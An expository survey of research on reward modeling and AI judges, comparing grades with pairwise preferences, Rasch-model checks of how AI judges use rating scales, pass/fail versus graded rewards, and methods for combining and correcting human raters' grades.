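Wang and colleagues collected HelpSteer2-Preference to compare grades with pairwise preferences on the same prompts and responses. Annotators saw both responses to a prompt, graded each one, then chose between them and explained their choice. The researchers trained regression models on the grades and Bradley–Terry models on the comparisons, starting from the same language model each time. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench overall and in three of its four categories.

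| Training | Overall | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades for five attributes | 92.4 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Helpfulness grades | 93.0 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Comparisons, plain loss | 91.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Helpfulness grades, then comparisons | 93.7 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| Helpfulness grades, then pairs made from grades | 92.9 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.6 |
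| Comparisons, then helpfulness grades | 92.2 | 84.9 | 91.5 | 93.7 |

The best model trained only on grades and the best one trained only on comparisons differ by 0.3 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little if the loss uses all the information in the labels. However, the best comparison-trained model uses a scaled loss that includes preference strength. A model trained on preferences without strength scores 1.5 points below the one trained on helpfulness grades.

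Training on helpfulness grades first and then on comparisons worked best. Replacing the comparisons with pairs derived from the grades left accuracy at about the level of grades alone, which suggests that the comparisons add information the grades lack. Reversing the two stages gave worse results, probably because a Bradley–Terry model's rewards can lie far outside the 0 to 4 range of the grades, so regression starts with very large errors.

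These differences are small. For a score near 93 percent on 2,985 tasks, sampling error is about half a point, although comparing models on the same tasks is more precise. The researchers also used RewardBench scores to choose which saved version of each model to report. When they removed 42 training prompts that shared wording with the benchmark, the combined model fell to 93.3 percent. They also dropped about a third of the comparison pairs because annotators disagreed about them, so the data weren't perfectly matched.

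Moving the parameters further in the direction they changed during the second stage raised the score to 94.1 percent. That put the model ahead of more than 140 others on RewardBench on 1 October 2024.

Real comparisons had a larger advantage over pairs made from grades when used for direct preference optimisation. The language model trained on real comparisons scored 52.8 on Arena Hard and 40.4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, another benchmark with an AI judge. The model trained on pairs made from grades scored 47.7 and 32.6. But the original model scored 55.7 and 38.1, so training on real comparisons improved only the AlpacaEval result.

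Regression models' scores are also easier for a developer to interpret than Bradley–Terry models' scores. Regression scores mostly fall between 0 and 4, and the guidelines describe what each number means. In the best Bradley–Terry model, a response with a reward of −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse one in its pair.

### Is the right order enough?

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model used to choose among responses only needs to rank them correctly. If the learned reward is a strictly increasing function of the true reward, best-of-N sampling chooses the same response with either one. The Bradley–Terry model also predicts how often people prefer one response to another, which is harder and unnecessary for this purpose. The paper was an oral presentation at ICLR 2025 under the title *Rethinking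 Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*.

One alternative treats the two responses in a pair as separate training examples. It labels the preferred response 1 and the rejected response 0, trains an ordinary yes/no classifier, and uses the classifier's log-odds as the reward. The classifier estimates how often a response beats a randomly drawn opponent. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, a response with a higher true reward has a better chance against every opponent, so its average win rate is higher. The log-odds therefore rank responses to the same prompt in the same order as the true rewards.

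The labels 1 and 0 don't share a common zero across prompts when all comparisons are within a prompt, even though they look like grades. A mediocre response wins most of its comparisons if the language model usually answers that prompt badly, while a good response to an easy prompt may win only half.

Sun and colleagues also prove that a model that agrees with nearly all the labels usually orders responses correctly by their true rewards. But the guarantee requires extremely clean labels, since even 99.9 percent agreement guarantees at most about 87 percent correct orderings. Even on the clearest pairs, Meta's Llama 2 reward model agreed with annotators only about four times in five.

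The evidence for the method comes mainly from simulations. In more than 12,000 runs, Sun and colleagues trained small reward models on responses from six language models. They used an existing reward model instead of human annotators to label the responses, with random errors that were more frequent when two responses had similar rewards. They tested each trained model by using it to choose the best of 500 responses, then scoring that choice with the reward model that had supplied the labels.

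Classifiers generally chose better responses than Bradley–Terry models, and remained better as the number of comparisons rose from 5,000 to 40,000. Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10 percent of the labels were wrong. Human preference labels probably contain more errors than that, which favours classification, but those errors may not follow the simulated pattern.

Comparing responses to different prompts improved results further, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality. Rewards vary more across prompts, so the simulated annotators made fewer mistakes. In one of the paper's calculations, doubling the spread of rewards raises the share of correct labels from 67 to 78 percent. This assumes that the difficulty of a comparison depends only on the difference in reward, but people may find it much harder to compare a recipe with a proof than to compare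 two recipes.

For reinforcement learning, the differences between rewards matter as well as their order. Suppose one language model's responses always have a true reward of 3, while another's have a reward of 1 or 4 with equal probability, so the averages are 3 and 2.5. Cubing the rewards preserves the order of all responses, but the averages become 27 and 32.5, so training would favour the worse model. Sun and colleagues tested only best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order of the rewards.

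### Do grades and choices agree?

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected grades from 1 to 7 and direct choices for the same 500 pairs of responses. They converted each pair of grades into a win or a tie and compared the result with the direct choice. The two differed for 59.4 percent of pairs.

Most disagreements between the two formats involve ties. In 45 percent of all pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. When both picked a winner, they picked different ones 34 percent of the time. Overall agreement was still poor, at 40.6 percent of pairs, compared with about 33 percent for unrelated labels with the same shares of wins and ties.

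The study can't show how much a person's grades contradict their own choices, because 13 people graded the responses and a different 13 made the choices. People also disagreed with each other when they used the same format. When Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's choices with the majority of three others, agreement was 62.7 percent, with half credit if only one side called a tie.

GPT-3.5-Turbo judged responses with both grades and pairwise preferences, and the two results differed for 58 percent of pairs. The researchers recorded a tie whenever its pairwise choice changed after they swapped the order of the responses, and 47.1 percent of its comparisons ended as ties. The disagreement therefore partly reflects its sensitivity to order. In a smaller test, GPT-4's results differed for 50 percent of pairs.

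Whether annotators see responses together or separately may matter as much as whether they grade them or choose between them. Bansal and colleagues also collected grades for two responses shown together. These gave a different result from the separate grades for 58 percent of pairs, about as often as grades and choices differed.

In HelpSteer2-Preference, the same annotators graded responses and chose between them, and the strong correlation between their grades and choices suggests much better agreement. But they saw both responses together and chose just after grading them, which probably encouraged consistent answers. In a better test, the same people would grade and choose on different days, and would repeat each task so that researchers could measure how much their answers vary anyway.

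Some disagreements between grades and pairwise preferences reflect different priorities. In one example from Bansal and colleagues, people who chose between two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull. People who graded each response separately penalised the denser one for its density and for not following the instructions.

The evaluation format can also change which reward model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's grades and another on its pairwise choices, then used each to select the best of 64 responses. They compared the selected responses with those of an older OpenAI model. When people chose between responses, the win rate rose from 33.9 percent without selection to 39.2 percent with the grade-trained model and 45.1 percent with the choice-trained model. When people graded responses instead, the win rate rose by 5.0 points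 with the grade-trained model and 4.3 points with the choice-trained model.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that, in each evaluation format, the reward model trained on that format does better. The results support this for choices, but the difference for grades, 0.7 points on 553 prompts, is too small to support it. The comparison also used more choices (46,500) than grades (24,600).

### Can comparisons show how much better a response is?

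Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always find the best language model using only comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Suppose one model corrects a dangerous medical error, while another improves the style of two other answers. The medical correction might be worth 100 and each style improvement 0.2, or the values might be the other way round. Every comparison has the same result in both cases, so a method that uses only comparisons must choose the same model in both and will be wrong in one of them.

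The theorem assumes that people always choose the response they prefer. If they sometimes make mistakes, how often they choose each response may indicate how strong their preference is. Whitfill and Slocum object that this frequency doesn't measure importance, and they also point out that most datasets contain only one comparison for each pair.

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) examines how much a developer can lose by using only comparisons. The paper treats training as learning which existing strategy a language model should use for each query. The table adapts one of its examples, using grades to measure quality. The model can't tell the three queries apart, so it must use one strategy for all three.

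| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Mean grade | Pairwise wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3.67 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2.33 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 3 |

Standard RLHF chooses strategy 1 because it wins the most comparisons, even though strategy 3 has the highest mean grade. If strategy 3 earned a 2 on every query instead of a 4, the comparison results would not change, but strategy 1 would be best. Only the grades distinguish these two cases.

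Zhao and colleagues prove that any training method based on comparisons will, in some cases, produce a model that is worse than the best available one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. It is a worst-case result, so typical losses may be much smaller.

They expect the problem to matter most for reasoning. A model that checks its work and backtracks may look worse on easy problems than one that answers directly, but it avoids serious failures on hard ones. Annotators who only compare responses may teach the model to stop checking.

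Ordinary grades remain an incomplete solution despite the theorems, because the steps between grades may differ in value. Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five annotators how much they would pay for the better response in each of more than 25,000 pairs. The annotators reported that this took about 6 to 10 percent longer than a plain choice. A model trained on these amounts predicted new amounts with 56 percent less squared error than a model trained on plain preferences. Some of this advantage is expected, because only one model learned from amounts of money, and the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't tie rewards to any currency.

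### The problem with people's numbers

The main argument for pairwise preferences is that raters use the same scale differently. A strict rater might give the better of two responses a 3, while a lenient rater gives the worse one a 4. The grades then put the responses in the wrong order, even though both raters would choose the better response if they compared the two directly.

A comparison cancels any strictness that affects both responses equally. It also protects against drift, such as a rater becoming stricter during the day, if the rater judges both responses at the same time. Differences in strictness can be large. In Bansal and colleagues' data, one person's grade differed from the rounded average of three others by 1.08 points on a seven-point scale. Developers can correct grades for strictness, but they need enough data to tell a strict rater from one who was given bad responses.

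Money has the same problem, since $5 may mean more to one person than to another. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation. This puts the annotators on a similar scale, but it would also hide a real difference if one annotator had received prompts with higher stakes.

Comparisons are noisy too. Wang and colleagues measured agreement on their graded comparisons with a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The raw labels scored 0.489. Agreement rose to 0.878 after the researchers removed outlying labels and pairs without a clear winner. The cleaned helpfulness grades scored 0.791, which isn't directly comparable to 0.878 because removing unclear pairs raises agreement by itself.

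### When to use each format

Grades are the better choice when a developer needs an absolute cutoff or wants to select responses across prompts. For this reason, Wang and colleagues recommend regression models for filtering training data. Raters need a shared standard, or they need to grade enough of the same responses for the developer to correct for their differences. Grades also cost less when each prompt has many responses, because grading five responses takes five grades while comparing every pair takes ten comparisons. Bansal and colleagues paid $150 to grade their responses with GPT-3.5-Turbo and $600 to compare them, with each pair shown in both orders.

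Pairwise comparisons are better for best-of-N sampling when the candidates are close in quality, because grades would often tie. They are also safer when each rater sees only a few responses, since the developer then has too little data to correct for how harshly each rater grades.

Wang and colleagues recommend Bradley–Terry models for reinforcement learning because they were the most accurate, but the best of them had first trained on grades. If annotators already read both responses, asking them to grade each one before choosing adds information with little extra reading. Graded comparisons are a compromise that records how strong a preference is without requiring an absolute standard. If the stakes vary widely between prompts, developers also need to ask annotators which improvements matter most, because a perfect medical answer and a perfect limerick get the same grade on a five-point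 scale.

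## Do AI judges use their grades as an ordered scale, and how many grades are worth keeping?

An AI judge asked for a grade from 1 to 5 may not use all five grades or follow their descriptions, though developers usually assume it will do both. It may give mostly 1s and 5s and hardly ever a 3, or it may favour certain numbers regardless of what they stand for.

### The Rasch model

Test designers use the many-facet Rasch model, which builds on the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, to check how raters use a scale. The model splits the odds between two neighbouring grades into four parts:

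$$\log\frac{P(g=k+1)}{P(g=k)} = s - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k$$

Here $s$ is the text's score, $\delta$ is the difficulty of the item (the survey question the rater answers), $\alpha$ is the rater's severity, and $\tau_k$ is the step from grade $k$ to grade $k+1$.

Suppose a text has a score of 2, the item has a difficulty of 0.5, the rater has a severity of 0.5, and the step from 3 to 4 is at 1. The right side is then 0, so a 3 and a 4 are equally likely. A rater whose severity is 1 higher chooses the 4 in 27 percent of the cases where the grade is a 3 or a 4.

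This is the neighbouring-grade split with the same score used at every step, so it shares the ordered logit's single-score assumption. But a step involves only grades k and k+1, while a cut point separates all the grades above k from the rest.

### What a disordered step means

Steps are disordered if a later step is lower than an earlier one. The table shows a three-grade scale for a text whose score minus difficulty and severity is 0.

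| Steps | Probability of 1, 2, 3 | Probability of more than 1 | Probability of more than 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, then 1 (ordered) | 0.21, 0.58, 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 1, then −1 (disordered) | 0.42, 0.16, 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

A 2 is the most likely grade only if the text's quality is above the first step and below the second. When the second step is lower than the first, no text can meet both conditions, so the most likely grade jumps from 1 to 3 as texts improve.

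Disordered steps make a grade of 2 rare, but the threshold probabilities are still in order. Their order could reverse only if a 2 had a negative probability. The error bounds for monotone answers therefore still apply.

A judge with disordered steps can also rank texts correctly. In the Rasch model, a higher score raises the probability of exceeding each grade below the top one, whatever the order of the steps, so the mean grade rises too. In the example, it rises about twice as fast with disordered steps, because the judge moves quickly from mostly 1s to mostly 3s.

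The usual remedy is to merge the rare grade with a neighbour. Merging two grades only deletes a cut point in an ordered logit, but it changes the form of the equation in the Rasch model, so the developer has to refit it. If the Rasch model is right, merging also discards information, because each extra point of score still multiplies the odds of a 2 over a 1 by 2.72.

### Nine AI judges on hate speech

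*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) fitted the model to nine AI judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B. Each judge rated up to 5,990 social media comments once on ten items, which ranged from general sentiment to calls for genocide. Nine items had five possible answers, and the tenth, an overall hate speech item, had three. The comments came from a collection that people had already rated. Because people wrote the comments, the results may not carry over to grades for AI responses.

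The steps were in order for sentiment, respect, humiliation and attack. Insult and status (whether a comment calls a group inferior) each had one step out of order. For dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the steps followed no overall order.

A developer who measured only agreement would probably have missed this. On a separate set of 70 comments, the judges' answers to the violence item had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. People's answers to the same item had an alpha of 0.697. High agreement and disordered steps can easily occur together. If every judge gave a 5 to the same few comments and a 1 to all the others, agreement would be perfect but the three middle grades would be unused.

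The judges may have used the violence item in roughly this way, since a comment usually either calls for violence or doesn't. Human ratings had the same problem. When the researchers fitted the model to them, they merged the five answers into two for dehumanisation, violence and genocide, because this improved the scale. Five degrees of agreement may be too many for these questions. For humiliation, they merged the human answers into three, while the AI judges used all five in order.

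Sachdeva and Boudol then merged the AI judges' answers in the same way as the human ones and compared the resulting scores. The Spearman correlation was 0.916, which means the judges ranked the comments much as people did. Because this result comes from the merged answers, it doesn't show how well the original five grades worked.

Question order also affected the ratings. When the genocide question came first and the sentiment question last, four of the nine judges became significantly less likely to give a more hateful rating. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of moving up one grade fell by a factor of 1.84.

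### Judging success and grading quality

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges that recognise success can also grade its quality. The 27 judges were given records of AI agents carrying out tasks on computers and phones. Three people labelled each of the 1,019 runs as a success or a failure, and senior reviewers settled the disagreements. The 440 successful runs also have human grades for efficiency and alignment. The judges' instructions define alignment as changing nothing beyond what the task required. The judges could grade each quality as 0, 0.5 or 1.

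The best judge on pass/fail, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7 percent of the time. The best judge on the grades, GPT-5.5, reached a macro-recall of only 63.5 percent. Macro-recall averages the share of correct answers at each true level, so a judge that always gives the same grade scores 50 percent. GPT-5.5 scored 89.8 percent on balanced accuracy, the equivalent measure for pass/fail, so the choice of measure does not explain the drop.

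The number of grades may not be the cause either. For scoring, Sun and colleagues used only two levels per quality, so each quality is a threshold question, like pass/fail. It may just be a harder question than whether the run succeeded. On 284 runs chosen for their difficulty, the best balanced accuracy on pass/fail was also only 69.7 percent.

Judges were slightly better at ranking runs than at assigning them the correct level. Sun and colleagues measured how often a judge gave the better of two runs the higher grade, counting ties as half. GPT-5.5 scored 66.7 percent, 3.2 points above its macro-recall, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 65.6 percent, 4.8 points above. The researchers conclude that the judges can tell the levels apart but put the boundaries in the wrong places. They found the problem was worst for alignment, where judges gave the top grade to almost every run.

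Better boundaries would probably recover only a few points. If a judge used just two grades, its two scores would be identical, so the gap must come from its use of a third grade or from successful runs that it labeled failures. An ordering score of 66.7 percent is also low, since random grades would score 50 percent.

### When only the scale changes

Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured how much a judge's grades depend on the scale in the prompt. They combined ten models, three levels of prompt detail and four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 with decimals, and 0 to 100) into 120 judge designs for each of two tasks, rating 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity. The researchers converted every rating to the 1 to 7 scale and compared it with the average of 10 human ratings for sentiment or 15 for toxicity.

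The table shows how many points a judge's bias moved on the 1 to 7 scale when the researchers changed one choice and kept the others fixed. Bias is the judge's average rating minus the average human rating.

| What changed | Sentiment | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Prompt detail | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Model | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The average effects are small, but the largest change from the scale alone was 0.93 points. Most of the effect on toxicity comes from the −3 to 3 scale, and without it the average effect falls to 0.07 points. More detailed prompts also reduced the scale's effect.

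The two finer scales had a mean absolute error of 0.44 points, compared with 0.55 for the two seven-point scales. This is only weak evidence that judges need more than seven grades, because the seven-point group includes the troublesome −3 to 3 scale, and the human reference is an average, such as 4.3, that no whole-number grade on a seven-point scale can match.

The scale can also change which judge looks best. For sentiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the top three of the ten models on the seven-point scales, but it came eighth to tenth on the 0 to 100 scale.

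### Reversing the numbers

If a rubric describes every grade in words, a judge that follows the descriptions should give the same assessment when "5 = excellent" becomes "1 = excellent". In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this with seven judges on five benchmarks. They reversed the numbers, left the criteria unchanged, and then converted the new grades back, which on a five-point scale means subtracting each grade from 6.

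Judges don't always repeat their own grades, even with the same prompt and the least random setting. The researchers therefore ran the normal scale twice and measured how much lower agreement was between the normal and reversed scales than between the two normal runs. The table gives the smallest and largest drop among the seven judges, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Scale | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
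|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 1 to 5 | 2.7 | 24.9 |
| BiGGen-Bench | 1 to 5 | 0.8 | 24.2 |
| RewardBench | 1 to 5 | 1.7 | 22.2 |
| JudgeBench | 1 to 5 | 0.0 | 16.1 |
| MT-Bench | 1 to 10 | 6.7 | 33.3 |

Agreement fell in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and by more than 2 points in 30 of them. The figure for MT-Bench isn't comparable with the others, because exact agreement is harder with ten grades.

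The repeat run changes which judges look reliable. On SummEval, a set of summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave the same grade on the normal and reversed scales 80.8 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4 81.9 percent. But when each judge graded again on the normal scale, Gemma repeated its grades 97.7 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 only 86.2 percent. Reversing the scale therefore lowered agreement by 16.9 points for Gemma and about 4 for GPT-5.4.

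Judges were usually most stable when they could check a text against a source. For six of the seven, reversal had the least effect on how they judged a summary's agreement with the original article, and the most effect on how they judged its coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges have to build their own standard for coherence, so the numbers can influence them more. They present this as a hypothesis, since some criteria don't fit the pattern.

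The loss of agreement doesn't measure the size of the changes, because a move from 4 to 3 counts as much as a move from 5 to 1. It also doesn't show that the grades on the normal scale are wrong. Scales where 1 is the best grade are less common, so judges may handle them worse. But a judge that treated the numbers only as labels wouldn't have this difficulty.

Kim and colleagues also averaged each normal grade with the converted reversed grade. On the two benchmarks with human grades, this brought judges closer to the human ranking in 13 of 14 cases, though often only slightly. For GPT-4o-mini on BiGGen-Bench, Kendall's τ rose from 0.316 to 0.356. On the three benchmarks with pairwise labels, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 cases and fell in two. Averaging any two runs reduces noise and breaks ties, so we can't tell from a comparison with a single run how much of the gain comes from using both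 directions.

### What a pass/fail grade leaves undetermined

If judges use fine scales imperfectly, a developer might prefer to ask only whether a response passes. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, examines what this loses. Suppose a judge's underlying scores across many responses follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a response passes if its score is above a cut point $\tau$. Then

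$$P(\text{pass}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu-\tau}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. One pass rate can't determine both the mean and the spread. With the cut point at 0, a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 1 give a pass rate of 69 percent. A mean of 1 and a spread of 2 give exactly the same rate.

A middle grade adds a second cut point. If "partly met" starts at −1, then 93 percent of responses get at least that grade in the first case and 84 percent in the second. More generally, each cut point gives one equation. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the values of $(\mu-\tau)/\sigma$ at the two cut points. The developer can read these off the grade shares, and subtracting one equation from the other gives

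$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{a_1 - a_2}$$

The mean then follows from either equation. In the first case, $a_1 = 1.5$ and $a_2 = 0.5$, so the spread is 1.

Collecting pass/fail grades on more criteria still doesn't determine the spread of each criterion's scores. The joint results can be used to work out how strongly the underlying scores correlate, but stretching one criterion's scores around its cut point changes neither the correlations nor any of the verdicts. Cole proves that if the scores are jointly normal, such stretches are the only changes to their distribution that can't be detected from pass/fail grades on all the criteria. Three grades remove the ambiguity for a criterion, as long as its cut points stay fixed. Statisticians already knew that one cut point doesn't determine the spread, but the application to AI judges whose verdicts serve as rewards is new.

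### Tests of the third grade

Cole tested the idea on responses to mathematics problems (MATH) and university science problems (SciBench). A fixed AI judge marked seven criteria as not met, partly met or fully met. Cole estimated the cut points and score distributions from 8,192 responses per dataset, then calculated the effect of widening the spread of one criterion around its pass mark by half.

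The pass/fail results stayed the same for all 14 combinations of criterion and dataset, as the theorem requires. With three grades, between 2 and 11 percent of the probability moved to different combinations of grades. In simulated samples of 1,024 responses, a statistical test detected the change at least 96.5 percent of the time, with a false alarm rate of 5 percent. The test used the exact distributions, so a developer who had to estimate them would do worse.

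Cole also fitted a more restrictive model, in which one shared quality moves all the criteria together. It predicted later grade shares better than assuming no change on MATH (an error of 0.119 against 0.322) and SciBench (0.076 against 0.314). It did worse on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with four criteria (0.142 against 0.106). Cole suggests that medical tasks vary so much that the criteria don't move together.

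The argument about two cut points doesn't depend on a shared quality, so the failure on HealthBench counts against the shared-quality model and not against that argument. A more serious concern for the argument is that the judge's cut points seemed to move. On MATH, the largest shift that the model couldn't explain was 0.236, while typical sampling noise was 0.029. If cut points move, a developer can't tell whether the spread of scores or the judge's standard has changed.

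Any scale with a limited number of grades, however fine, hides changes within a grade. Even with exact scores, developers can't tell from the scores alone why they rose on every criterion together. The cause could be better responses or something else that affects every criterion. To find out which, developers need outside evidence, such as human grades or answers they can check.

### Three grades or more?

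In Cole's model, a fourth or fifth grade provides no more information about the mean and the spread than three grades do. Extra grades do provide more information about the distribution if the scores aren't normal. But each one adds another cut point that has to stay fixed, and more of the grades may be rare. The judge gave the middle grade in about 17 percent of its ratings overall, and in only 7 percent for one criterion.

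Extra grades also help to tell individual responses apart, but the benefit shrinks quickly. If quality follows a normal distribution, the judge perceives it without error, and the cut points are optimal, two grades preserve 64 percent of the variance in quality, three preserve 81 percent, five 92 percent, seven 96 percent and ten 98 percent. Noise in the judge's perception makes the later gains even smaller. Liu, Pan and colleagues found similarly shrinking gains in their experiment with preference labels.

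These calculations support using at least three grades and give little reason to go beyond five or seven. They assume that the judge can tell the grades apart, but *OSReward* and *Rating the Raters* show that this is not always true. Even an unreliable middle grade can be better than none, because ordering two thirds of pairs correctly is more useful than leaving them tied, provided the mistakes are random rather than systematic.

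Developers can decide how many grades to keep after collecting the data, because they can merge grades at that point. But they can't recover a middle grade that the judge never reported.

### Counting requirements instead of crossing thresholds

*OmniVerifier-C1* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues for training image generators with graded rewards. Its AI judge splits a prompt into separate requirements, such as the right objects, colours and positions, and checks whether the image meets each one. The graded reward is the share of requirements met, while the pass/fail reward is 1 if the image meets all of them and 0 otherwise.

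They compare how often each reward puts two images in the right order when the images meet different numbers of requirements. If $q_k$ is the probability that an image meets exactly k of K requirements, the pass/fail reward succeeds with probability

$$\frac{2q_K(1-q_K)}{1-\sum_{k=0}^{K} q_k^2}$$

Suppose images meet 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of four requirements with probabilities 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.25. By the formula, the pass/fail reward prefers the better image in 52 percent of pairs that differ in quality. The other 48 percent are ties between two imperfect images, so the reward never prefers the worse image. But ties are a problem for reinforcement learning methods that compare several images for the same prompt, because if none of the images passes, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them.

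The graded reward necessarily orders 100 percent of these pairs correctly, because Liu and colleagues define true quality as the number of requirements met and assume that the judge counts them correctly. The result shows what pass/fail loses compared with the count, but not whether the count matches what people value.

Their experiments provide more direct evidence. The table gives scores on GenEval, which tests whether generated images match their prompts. UnifiedReward is an existing reward model that also gives continuous scores.

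| Reward used in training | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Pass/fail | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Share of requirements met | 0.77 | 0.79 |

The graded reward raised both models' scores by 0.11, while the pass/fail reward raised them by 0.02. Some of this advantage may come from the judges rather than the reward format, because the researchers trained a separate judge for each format. On a benchmark of visual checking, the graded judge scored 0.684 and the best pass/fail judge scored 0.672. A cleaner test would use the graded judge for both rewards, with the pass/fail reward giving a 1 only when the judge answers yes to every question.

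If the answers to four threshold questions are monotone, the number of yeses determines every answer, but a count of four separate requirements usually doesn't show which ones were met. An image can have the wrong colour and the right position, or the reverse, so all 16 patterns of answers are possible. Six of them have two yeses, and the count treats those six as equally good. It also gives every requirement the same weight, so a missing main object lowers the count no more than a slightly wrong colour does.

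The count still can't be off by more than the number of requirements the judge gets wrong. But a wrong yes and a wrong no can now cancel out, with no contradiction to reveal the mistakes.

The Rasch model gives a condition under which the count measures a single quality. Suppose each requirement has its own difficulty, the odds of meeting it depend only on the image's score minus that difficulty, and the answers are otherwise independent. The count then contains all the information in the answers about the score, so it doesn't matter which requirements the image met. Developers who keep the separate answers can test this condition, and can also give the main object more weight than its colour.

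## How should grades from several raters be combined?

Suppose 60 percent of raters give response L a 5 and 40 percent give it a 1, while every rater gives response M a 4. The means are 3.4 for L and 4 for M, so M ranks first by mean. The medians are 5 for L and 4 for M, so L ranks first by median. If the developer numbers the top grade 10 instead of 5, the mean for L rises to 6.4 and L ranks first by both rules. The means are equal when the top grade is numbered 6, and L has the higher mean when it is numbered above 6.

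The medians keep their order under any numbering that gives higher grades higher numbers, but a few raters can shift a median by several grades. If the share of 5s for L fell from 60 to 49 percent and the rest were 1s, its median would drop from 5 to 1, while its mean would fall only from 3.4 to 2.96.

### Voting on each threshold

Raters can also vote on each threshold question, which asks whether a response's grade is above $k$. Let $v_k$ be the number of raters, out of $n$, who say yes. Everyone who grades a response above $k+1$ also grades it above $k$, so $v_k$ never rises with $k$. If a majority says yes at $k+1$, a majority therefore also says yes at $k$, which makes the majority's answers monotone.

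Adding 1 to the number of yeses among these answers gives the median grade. With an odd number of raters, more than half of the grades exceed $k$ exactly when the middle grade does, so the vote on every threshold matches the answer for the middle grade. With an even number of raters, requiring a strict majority gives the lower of the two middle grades.

Adding up the shares of yes answers instead gives the mean grade minus 1, as adding up the threshold probabilities did. For response L, the share is 0.6 at all four thresholds, so the vote gives four yeses and a grade of 5, while the shares add up to 2.4 and give a mean of 3.4.

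The median doesn't distinguish a 60 percent majority from unanimity. The mean does, but it doesn't show how far apart the raters were. A response with 60 percent 3s and 40 percent 4s also has a mean of 3.4, although its raters nearly agree. Storing the share of raters who chose each of the four grades preserves the whole distribution, so a developer can choose a rule later.

The vote can require more than a simple majority. If each threshold needs 75 percent yes answers, L gets a 1 and M still gets a 4. The same proof shows that the answers are monotone, and the rule still uses only the order of the grades. A stricter requirement suits developers who lose more from a bad response than they gain from an excellent one.

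### Correcting for strict and lenient raters

When different people grade different responses, a response can get a low grade just because a strict rater graded it. Suppose a strict rater gives four responses 2, 1, 3 and 2, and a lenient rater gives the same responses 4, 2, 4 and 4. The lenient rater's mean is 1.5 higher. The strict rater then gives a new response a 3, and the lenient rater gives another a 4. Adding half the difference in means (0.75) to the strict rater's grade and subtracting it from the lenient rater's gives 3.75 and 3.25, so the strict rater's response now ranks higher.

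Four shared responses are too few to make this reversal reliable. The raters differed by 2, 1, 1 and 2 grades on them, so the average difference of 1.5 has a standard error of about 0.29. The corrected gap is only 0.5, and each new response has one noisy grade.

Adding a constant also assumes that the steps between grades are equal, and it would turn a strict rater's 5 into a 5.75. The many-facet Rasch model instead estimates rater severity in log-odds, along with response quality and the steps between grades.

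If every rater grades every response, correcting for rater severity shifts all the mean grades by the same amount, so their order doesn't change. The correction then matters only when the means are compared with an absolute cutoff.

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the Rasch model to 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had collected to compare 19 sources of news summaries. Fifteen raters graded accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality from 1 to 7. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. By raw means, a model trained on the news dataset's own reference summaries ranked just above one trained with human feedback. These two swapped places even in a statistical model without terms for rater severity, so severity can't explain that swap. Adding those terms changed the ranking more.

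The new ranking isn't necessarily more accurate. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model for each source because they couldn't estimate a joint one, so comparing the sources assumes that the separate scales have the same zero point. A better test would be to see which ranking more accurately predicts new raters' grades.

### When raters share too few responses

Suppose raters 1 and 2 grade only English responses, and raters 3 and 4 grade only French ones. Every response has two grades, but the developer can't compare the quality of English and French responses, because adding 1 to the quality of every French response and 1 to the severity of raters 3 and 4 leaves all the predicted grades unchanged.

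*Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* describes the same problem for test takers who answer different questions. *Subset connectedness*, a help page for the Rasch software Winsteps, explains that comparisons within each group remain valid.

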